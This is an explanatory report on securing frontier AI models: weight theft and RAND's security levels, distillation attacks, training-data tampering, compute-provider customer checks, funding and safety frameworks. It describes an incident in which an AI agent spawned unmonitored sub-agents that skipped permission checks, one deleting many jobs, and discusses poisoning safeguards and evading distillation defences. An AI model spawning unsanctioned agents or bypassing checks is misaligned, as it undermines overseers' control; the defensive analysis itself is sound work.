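Someone who steals a model's weights can use them much like an open-weight model, without the developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring. The developer can't withdraw the stolen copy and may not know it exists, since the most advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years, according to RAND (2024).

Theft also saves the thief most of the cost of developing a model. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while using it to write about 750 words cost less than half a cent. A thief would still need suitable computers and the model's architecture, which is how its parts fit together. But the architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief who has the weights might be able to work it out.

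According to RAND, one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked by 2024 and could not be taken back. The two models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. A state that stole a model could lose control of its copy in the same way, and much less capable groups could then obtain it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) describes the protection needed against one of these classes, and includes all the measures from the levels below it:

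| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Standard commercial security, access controls, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Far fewer people with access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
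| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete network isolation for nearly all copies, supervised access for everyone, highly trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

A company that fully met level 3 should be able to stop most non-state groups that might want a model for weapons work. Level 4 is for attackers that can run more than 100 operations a year, and level 5 is for the handful of operations that a leading state considers most important.

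RAND describes the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not a formal standard. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels, differed over details of the third, and disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

Advances in AI may also make the levels out of date. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes that AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state operations had over individual hackers. If so, stopping a criminal group today may require defences that RAND thought necessary only against states.

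### How the defences work

A company usually has more than one copy of a model's weights. It may keep some for research and internal use, run others for customers, and place some with partners. One poorly protected copy can make strong security elsewhere useless, so RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

The next step is to limit what people can do with those copies. Most employees who work with a model need to run it but don't need the file itself. At level 3, they use the weights through simple software that makes copying difficult, and especially sensitive actions need a second person's approval. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have any access to the weights, while others considered such a low number unnecessary or impractical. The number matters less with better software, which lets more people work with a model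 without being able to take it.

Because a leading model's weights take up terabytes, a company can also slow theft by limiting how much data leaves its systems. If a system could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte file would take 100 days to copy, giving the security team more time to notice. At level 4, hardware enforces the limit, so an intruder who takes over the software can't simply raise it. The experts were divided on this measure too. Some called it extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

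Encryption protects weights while they are stored or sent between computers, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect them during use as well. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that companies should work towards adopting it, although it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

Technical measures do little to stop an employee who helps a thief, or an intruder who walks into the building. RAND's security levels therefore include guards, searches for unauthorised devices and programmes to detect insider threats. At level 4, a company would also vet its investors and occasionally test its employees' integrity. RAND stresses that extra strength in one area doesn't make up for a weakness in another.

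Many weights are also stored in other companies' data centres. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a developer's security can be no better than that of the companies that host its weights. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. According to the post, this includes teams at the hosting companies, which Anthropic probably could not stop. The post acknowledges that the commitment is somewhat ambiguous, but the general point applies to any developer that rents its computers. Shared platforms are also vulnerable. OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026), which mentions several recent breaches.

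### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on the security reviews on 4 December 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). It attributed the rating of both companies at or just below level 3 to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither fully met level 3 and that their security was well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about risk.

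Anthropic disputed how the report described the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a judgement as precise as "just below level 3", because outsiders cannot see many of the relevant measures. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered requests for comment.

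The dispute matters less for attacks by states, because Anthropic had already said much the same about itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, summarises the company's account of its weight security. Anthropic says it designed its current protections to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with states that combine several zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker). It adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers.

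RAND's definition of level 3 includes insider threats, so excluding sophisticated insiders might help explain a rating just below that level. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised protection only against "basic insider risk".

Anthropic lists ten controls for its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access, hardware security keys, and a rule that only approved programs can run. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies, points out that the last is a level 4 measure. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are also a step towards level 4, but the company enforces them in its network, whereas RAND recommends enforcing them in hardware. A single rating can therefore hide a mixture of stronger and weaker defences. Outsiders can't easily judge the mixture, because Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the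 public version and didn't identify which six.

Both companies have also had more ordinary lapses. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview through a misconfigured website system, and later that month it exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. That spring, contractors got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview and could use the model, but they did not take its weights, according to The Next Web. In September, researchers from a small Indian security firm broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). These incidents make it harder to believe that the companies could keep out a patient intelligence service, though they don't show that anyone could have stolen a model.

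Security at AI companies has improved a great deal from a very low starting point. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former employee recalls that Anthropic's whole security team in 2022 was two people working part time. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies are now hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies. RAND considers experience with such adversaries essential at security level 4.

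Much less is public about other developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 developers whose policies cover the security of model weights. But a policy can set a low target, and Google DeepMind has argued for a fairly low security level for models that could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Why level 5 is so hard to reach

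RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it, and that some of the work could take years.

Commercial models are hard to protect mainly because they have to be available to millions of people over the internet, while their weights would be safest on a computer with no outside connection. RAND recommends isolating every copy except those that serve customers. For those, it recommends developing hardware that holds the weights and can be used only through a very limited interface. Existing security hardware does this for encryption keys, which are tiny compared with a model.

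Isolation also makes work harder for the people who build models. Researchers constantly run, modify and compare models, and in an isolated facility they would need supervision to enter and could take very little data out. If a critical system failed, engineers could not connect an outside device to fix it, because level 5 puts security ahead of keeping the service running. The company would also have to make its own hardware and software or buy them from a few extremely reliable suppliers. A company that accepted these restrictions while its competitors did not would probably fall behind them.

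Even then, success would not be certain. RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Hackers linked to China are now suspected of using AI to get into sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

Anthropic has started to test what such extreme security would involve. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist. By October, it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and run real workloads to see how much productivity it would lose. The prototype did not fully test level 5 because the company gave less attention to physical security. Anthropic has since begun adding some of the controls to its working systems and plans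 to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of more conventional security improvements by July 2027. It recently added goals for physical security because it is building its own data centres. These goals do not commit it to reaching RAND's level 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company's recommendations for the whole industry refer to level 4, which is still above where the reviews placed Anthropic.

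Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect, ai.rud.is reports. New computing capacity creates more places to attack, and some of the companies that provide it have weaker security than others. AI is also improving faster than defences are. Making hosted models harder to misuse, through better classifiers and customer checks, increases the need for security too, because a state that can no longer get unrestricted answers through a false account has more reason to steal the weights.

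### Models that stay inside the company

The most dangerous model to have stolen may be an unreleased one. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily for coding and other work, and that the company had no plans to release it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi criticises Anthropic for protecting such a model with a standard that doesn't cover attacks by states.

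A model can be worth stealing even if it isn't unusually capable. Companies keep versions without trained refusals to test what a model can do. They may also train a version to be good at something dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before its release. A thief who stole one of these versions would have no refusals to remove.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies protect unpublished models more strictly than the ones they sell, a policy it calls differential security. A company would first list all the models it uses internally, including modified versions of public ones. An automated check would then pick out those that need a full risk assessment, which would consider what a thief could do with the model and which internal systems the model can reach. Any model that posed more risk than the company's leading public one would get at least enough protection to stop the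 attackers at RAND's level 4.

OpenAI has accepted part of this idea. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached or is expected to reach "Critical", the company's highest risk category, even if the company never releases it. The requirement doesn't cover models that are more dangerous than the public ones but fall short of Critical. It could also miss a modified version that a small research team uses and nobody has formally evaluated.

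The proposal makes sense because an internal model doesn't have to serve millions of customers, which removes the biggest obstacle to isolating it. Isolation should be easiest for a specialised version that only a few safety researchers need. A model like Model 2 would be much harder to isolate, because employees across the company rely on it for everyday work. The essay therefore recommends asking staff how stricter rules would affect them, and testing security measures on the internal models before applying them more widely.

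It is unclear whether either company already does this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the December ratings apply to the companies, not particular models, so they don't show whether the strongest internal models get extra protection.

Companies also need to watch what internal models do, since a model with access to sensitive systems could leak or damage them. The August risk report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks and that nobody was monitoring. The company found out when one of them deleted many other jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees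 or all use of its sensitive systems.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, copies the other model's abilities without requiring access to its weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation an attack when someone does it systematically and without permission, by getting around controls such as regional restrictions.

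In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI warned that AI companies based in China were systematically extracting capabilities from leading American models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the aim as capturing a model's outputs and understanding its reasoning to train a different model. The same month, Anthropic described "an industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy one of its models, as quoted by WDBO, an American radio station. The campaign was the only case in the company's misuse report that involved its most powerful class of models.

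A distilled copy is usually less complete than stolen weights, but making one requires much less hacking skill. It requires collecting many of the model's answers. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they measurably improve another model's performance on high-risk tasks in coding, hacking or biology. Developers can therefore look for accounts that send unusually many requests, and RAND's level 3 includes a limit on how much each account can use a model. Someone who spreads the requests over many accounts is harder to notice.

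Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable to someone copying the model, so Anthropic shows users only a summary. When Claude Fable 5 works with software tools, it writes short explanations between steps, and Anthropic now has a smaller model replace many of these with briefer paraphrases. Fable 5 also restricts requests related to distillation, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

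Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the altered transcripts. The defences clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and hacking, but results were mixed in biology, the subject that matters most for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic says the defences are "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get around them. They also leave honest users seeing less of how the model reached its answer.

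A copy trained on a model's answers may not inherit its safeguards. Classifiers don't carry over, because they are separate from the answers. The copy might learn to refuse some requests if its training examples include refusals, but whoever makes it can leave those examples out. The original's classifiers do offer some indirect protection, because they keep the most dangerous answers out of the training examples. The copy would then need another source for that knowledge, such as its own pre-training data. It could still become better at planning experiments or solving technical problems, and apply those skills to the knowledge it already has.

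Anthropic worries that a copy might have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, but there is little public evidence on how often this happens. US government testers found that Chinese open-weight models answered sensitive biology questions more readily than American models did, though that comparison doesn't show whether distillation contributed. But if a company published the weights of a distilled model, anyone could download a model with abilities that the original developer had used classifiers to restrict.

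### Tampering with training data

An attacker might also want to tamper with a model rather than steal it. Refusals and classifiers depend on training examples, so someone who altered those examples might weaken a safeguard or create a hidden exception to it. The company would then release the model without knowing about the fault. RAND's study deliberately limits its security levels to theft, so a high level doesn't guarantee that a model's safeguards are sound.

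Unwanted data can easily get through. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that it had repeatedly trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude, which came from research into AI deception. Copies of the transcripts had spread to other websites without the markers that identify them. The filters that should have caught them were also misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. Anthropic suspects that every model it has released with knowledge from after December 2024 learned from at least some of this material.

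A filter that misses well-known documents for that long could also miss ones that an attacker had disguised, although nobody planted these transcripts and they had nothing to do with weapons. As thezvi observes, the same report argues that deliberately poisoning the company's data would be difficult.

By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for signs of tampering by outsiders, employees or AI models. It has also built a prototype that checks whether the answers users receive come from the intended weights. The check could reveal that someone had swapped or altered a model after training, but not that the company had unknowingly trained the intended model on corrupted data.

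## What can providers of computing power check?

Cloud companies rent out computers, including the specialised chips that train and run AI models. They know whose account is paying and how much computing power it uses, but they usually can't tell whether the customer is training a model on English text or on virus genomes. Most proposed checks therefore depend on who the customer is and how large the job is. Such checks could reveal a very large training run but would miss much of the biological work described earlier, because most biological AI tools need comparatively little computing power and fine-tuning needs even less.

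### What a cloud company can see

Customers can open an account with little information. Providers told the US government that they have no standard set of questions for new customers but normally require an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The bureau handles export controls for the Commerce Department. Large providers commonly make customers apply for a higher quota before renting many advanced chips, and that application would be a natural time to ask for more information.

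Once a job is running, the provider can see which chips the customer is using, for how long, and how much data moves between them. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the running time gives an upper limit on how much computation the job has done. Hundreds of chips exchanging data continuously for weeks are probably training a large model, while chips whose workload rises and falls with the time of day are more likely to be answering users' requests.

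A job's data and purpose are much harder to see. Cloud contracts usually restrict the provider's access to customers' data, and customers often encrypt it. Confidential computing, which AI companies want to use to protect their weights, would also hide a job from the owner of the machine. A provider that did look at the data would still need a virologist to judge what the work was for. Providers can see more when they sell a finished service, such as one that fine-tunes a model on files the customer uploads, because their own software then handles the data.

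When computing power is sold through a reseller, the provider may not even know who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that foreign companies that resell American cloud services might not record who their users are, and that people who misuse one service can quickly move to another.

### The proposed checks

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed similar rules for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power for AI. The government could require these companies to report high-risk customers and refuse service to particular ones.

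*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that providers log all use under a verified identity and refuse to supply more than a set amount of computing power to anyone unverified. Regulators would inspect the logs and the providers' systems. The proposal is meant to let governments pause the development of the most advanced AI, so its thresholds are aimed at jobs that need much more computing power than a typical biological model does.

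A provider could also set conditions for biological work. For example, a customer asking for a higher quota might have to declare whether the job involves viruses that infect humans, and name someone at their institution who oversees biosafety. Some DNA synthesis companies already ask for that kind of approval. The provider couldn't easily verify the declaration, and a dishonest customer could leave the viruses out. But a false answer would give the provider grounds to close the account, and honest researchers would have to consider the risk before starting.

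### What the United States has required

US policy on cloud customers began as a response to hacking. In January 2021, a White House order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added two reporting duties, one for developers and one for owners of large computing clusters. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is one step of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. According to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), developers' reports had to cover training, testing and data ownership, and cluster owners had to disclose their clusters'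 location and capacity.

The second duty applied to cloud companies, and the Commerce Department proposed rules for it in January 2024. Providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal left two gaps in protection against biological weapons. It didn't cover American customers, and it required reports only on models useful for hacking, so a foreign group could have trained a model of biological viruses without the provider having to report it.

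President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the biological threshold and the basis for the cloud companies' reports. The 2021 order on customer identity was separate, but the identity rule is apparently still unfinished. In a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed it as proposed but not enacted.

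Later federal measures have not clearly filled the gap. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that a June 2026 order created a voluntary, cybersecurity-only review of advanced models. The administration has since set up a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

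An export control that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the closest thing to a customer check now in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop people getting around limits on chip exports by renting the chips in a third country. The rule requires a company to get a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

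Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold in the government's unit of chip performance. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. Data centres that already serve such customers above this level have 90 days to get a licence, and the government is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, but whether it applies does not depend on the purpose of a biological job.

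Congress is focusing on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three pending bills that would create a federal regulator to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could presumably include computing power.

### Why thresholds miss most biological work

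A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. When researchers fine-tuned the 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* models on 300 million tokens of hazardous-topic text, the job therefore took about 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million operations, or 1.2 × 10^19. The table compares this with other jobs, assuming that an H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

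| Job or threshold | Operations | Time on H100 chips | Above a 2023 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a *Deep Ignorance* model | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1 chip for 9 hours | No |
| Pre-training the same model | 2.3 × 10^22 | 8 chips for 12 weeks | No |
| *Threshold for biological sequence models* | 10^23 | 8 chips for a year | |
| Training the largest Evo 2 model (40 billion parameters) | 2 × 10^24 | 1,000 chips for 2 months | Yes, the biological one |
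| *Threshold for all other models* | 10^26 | 8,000 chips for a year | |

The lower threshold would have covered Evo 2, which is far below the general one, but not the fine-tuning that weakened Evo 2's safeguard. Fine-tuning the model would reach 10^23 operations on its own only with more than 400 billion base pairs of data, as much as about 14 million coronavirus genomes. A regulator could also count the original training, but the cloud company would see only the new job.

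Fine-tuning a language model is even easier to miss. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the *Deep Ignorance* job would cost less than $30. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch students who rent one chip for a day. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* rejects such a low threshold because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. The paper concedes that the scheme would therefore miss some models that malicious actors build or use.

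The November export rule has the same weakness. A data centre could rent just under 760 H100s to a Chinese company without the new licence requirement applying. On the same assumptions, these chips could perform 10^23 operations in about four days and train a model the size of Evo 2 in about 12 weeks.

Thresholds also fail to catch some thieves. A stolen one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so running it for a small group would look like an ordinary business job. People who need little computing power can also buy their own chips or use a university's, without ever dealing with a cloud company.

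### How quickly a fixed threshold loosens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match an earlier model with about a sixth of the computing power after one year and about 1/36 after two.

A fixed threshold is therefore 36 times looser after two years. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations would be as capable as one that needed 3.6 × 10^27 when the government set the limit. To keep the limit equally strict, the government would have to lower it to about 2.8 × 10^24, and each reduction would increase the number of ordinary developers who have to report.

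The estimate is for general-purpose models, and progress in biology may be slower because it depends heavily on new laboratory data. If biological models improved as fast, a developer could match Evo 2 after two years with about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is below even the biological threshold. If their efficiency only doubled each year, the threshold would be four times looser after two years, rather than 36 times.

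Even the most advanced language models can now fall below the 2023 order's main threshold of 10^26 operations in training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so large purchases of it are worth watching even if they are a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is.

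Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend rules based on both computing power and biological capability. This makes sense for developers, who can test their models before release, but it doesn't help a cloud company decide which jobs to question, because nobody can test a model that the customer hasn't trained yet. Some laws also place lighter duties on small developers. California's frontier AI law places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes the university groups that build most biological tools.

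### Checks by platforms that host models

Small jobs may be easier to catch when someone publishes the resulting model. Unlike a cloud company, a site such as Hugging Face has the finished model and usually a description of it. The site already lets developers require users to share contact details and accept conditions before downloading a model, and developers can approve each request themselves.

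A platform could make this the default for biological models above a certain risk level, and ask uploaders what data they used and whether they assessed the risk. It could also apply a model's conditions to modified versions when it can identify the original. If someone added pathogen data to a restricted model and uploaded the result, the platform could hold it for review before publishing it.

Testing every upload for dangerous abilities would be much harder. Hugging Face hosts more than a million models, and few people have the expertise to assess the biological ones. A developer whose model is rejected can also post it on another site or a personal web page. Platform checks are therefore most useful for stopping well-meaning researchers from carelessly publishing models that others could misuse. These checks don't cover models that someone fine-tunes and keeps private.

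### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

The Bureau of Industry and Security summarised commenters' objections to the US identity rule. Some asked how providers could collect and process identity records without breaking European and Californian privacy law. Most thought the costs would be substantial. The bureau responded by allowing for each provider's size and risk, and by offering exemptions to companies that follow good security practices against abuse. Some commenters opposed any exemptions, arguing that they would weaken the rule.

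Others warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. The bureau had also proposed powers to restrict or ban particular customers and countries, and the commenters thought the threat alone could drive business away from American companies. Customers leaving could also hurt security, because the US government would know less about them. International rules would reduce this problem, but a country that declined to join could attract customers refused everywhere else.

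The most serious objection is that the checks might not work. Some commenters thought skilled hackers would easily avoid identity checks. The technology think tank ITIF agreed with the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American cloud services, but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective. The scientists who evaded Anthropic's regional limits are a reason to share these doubts. Dettman and colleagues' seven priorities for preventing AI-enabled biological threats do not include customer checks by computing providers.

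The checks could still be worthwhile as one layer of protection if they are cheap and apply mainly to large rentals. A verified identity gives investigators a lead, and having to provide one may deter people with only a casual interest in a weapon. Provider records could also help a government verify what developers report about their largest models. Kaplan says public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high, whereas a company that rents out the chips can calculate a limit from its own logs.

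## Who funds these protections, and who requires them?

AI companies pay to protect the models they sell. Philanthropies, governments and universities have to cover most of the rest, and the biological tools and data that anyone can download seem to get the least funding. The European Union and California have turned some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, and New York will follow in January 2027. These laws are aimed at developers of large general-purpose models, so research grants are probably the best way to reach the university groups that build most biological tools.

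### Who pays for what

Companies pay for their own classifiers, security staff and jailbreak bounties, but rarely say how much they spend. They also pool some money through the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of advanced models.

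The philanthropies active in this area include Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, and Sentinel Bio, which concentrates on catastrophic biological risks. Their money is hard to trace to a particular protection. For example, RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026) was funded by the organisation's investment fund and unrestricted gifts, including one recommended by Coefficient Giving. RAND names the donors but not the amounts, and unrestricted gifts aren't tied to any one project. RAND says donors don't influence its findings. Donors can still affect which questions researchers have time to study.

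Governments mostly pay for testing. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, while the US Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the body now called CAISI. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS asks Congress to fund CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

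Foreign ministries have much larger programmes for keeping weapons materials out of the wrong hands. In 2002, the Group of Eight countries founded the Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction and pledged up to $20 billion over ten years, 2,000 times the AI Safety Fund's starting budget. The money was at first mainly for destroying or securing what the Soviet Union had left behind. The partnership now has about 30 members and also works on biological security. Guarding laboratories and nuclear material helps against attackers whether or not they use AI, but it does not protect models or datasets.

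Nobody seems to have published a total for spending on the protections in the table below. The last column is therefore a judgement based on how far each protection has progressed rather than on budgets.

| What needs protecting | Who mainly pays | How well covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models and unpublished weights | The companies that own them | Best, though below what a leading state could defeat |
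| Evidence on how much AI helps attackers | Companies, the Frontier Model Forum, government institutes | A few large trials, almost all in biology |
| Open-weight models | The developer, before release | Little worst-case testing, and almost nothing after release |
| Hazardous biological data | Researchers and database operators | Detailed proposals, but no shared secure platform for training AI |
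| Biological AI tools | University groups, from research grants | Very thin: fewer than 20 specialised tools have a documented safeguard |
| DNA orders | The companies that make DNA | Uneven, because not every company has to screen |

A company's business would suffer if it lost its model's weights or if its model were used in an attack, so it has a commercial reason to spend on protection. A university group that publishes a protein model has no customers to lose, and the harm from a mistake would fall on everyone else. This is the usual argument for public funding.

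Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion through 2024. A protection that lowered the chance of one such pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent almost $14 billion in expected economic losses. No one can measure such a small change in risk, but several of the protections described so far would cost a tiny fraction of that amount.

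This work needs trained people as well as more money. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that ways to reduce the risk exist but that the teams to research and deploy them do not. METR made a similar point about laboratory trials. A funder that wants more trials may first have to pay to train people to run them.

### Conditions on grants

A funder can also protect data and tools by attaching conditions to the research it already pays for. These conditions can reach the university groups that build most biological models, because nearly all of them need grants. The groups are too small for the AI laws to cover and often use too little computing power for a cloud company to notice.

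If a university team applies for money to measure how mutations affect an animal virus and to train a model on the results, the funder could first ask for a risk assessment. RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026) describes one possible method, which rates AI-assisted changes to a virus by how severe the result could be and how much technical capability someone would need. RAND proposes it as a possible basis for federal funding requirements.

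If the project scored high for risk, the grant could require the team to put the new data behind access controls, such as the Biosecurity Data Levels. It could also require a second risk review before the team publishes the model, because nobody knows at the application stage what the model will be able to do. The funder might hold back the last payment until that review is finished. For a hazardous model, the funder could require a hosted version and minimum security for the weights.

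Funders have a major advantage because they can set terms before the data or weights exist. Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's August 2026 biosecurity strategy, told Axios that governments should build "biodata factories" to help cure diseases but reserve the most easily misused datasets for legitimate scientists.

Such conditions have precedents. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies with robust screening. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want all federal research funding to require compliance with biosafety and biosecurity rules.

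But many existing conditions encourage researchers to share openly. Since 2023, the NIH has required most grant applicants to plan for sharing their data, and most journals want data and tools to be open. A funder that wants restricted access would have to say clearly which rule takes precedence. It should also pay for the hosting, since the grant may end within a few years and a vetted service needs staff for as long as it runs. Otherwise the team will probably either publish the model anyway or shut it down.

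Grant conditions can't bind companies or wealthy individuals who don't need the money. Funders may also be poor judges of projects they have chosen to support, as Bloomfield and colleagues argued about the NIH. An outside reviewer would reduce that problem, though small funders would probably have to share one to afford it.

### From a test result to a safeguard

Companies set requirements for themselves in safety frameworks, which state what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. A framework describes a level of ability, called a capability threshold, and lists the safeguards a model must have once it reaches that level.

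Under its framework, as METR quotes it, OpenAI may not release a model with "High" biological capability, for example, until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It reaches the next threshold, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of creating a threat through connected equipment without human help.

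In September 2024 OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. By early 2025 OpenAI considered another product, deep research, "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out how fast this was. As recently as December 2024, a large group of academic and industry researchers had concluded from the published evidence that current models posed no immediate biological risk.

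OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software for the user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. It did the same the next month with GPT-5, and the safeguards for that model include a two-stage biology classifier. OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below the High threshold and therefore published its weights.

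The precaution was sensible, because a test that can prove a model dangerous may come too late. Much also depends on OpenAI's judgement, since the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight said when they would stop developing a model. Seven committed to tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities. Without such tests, a company could keep a model's measured abilities below its threshold by testing less thoroughly.

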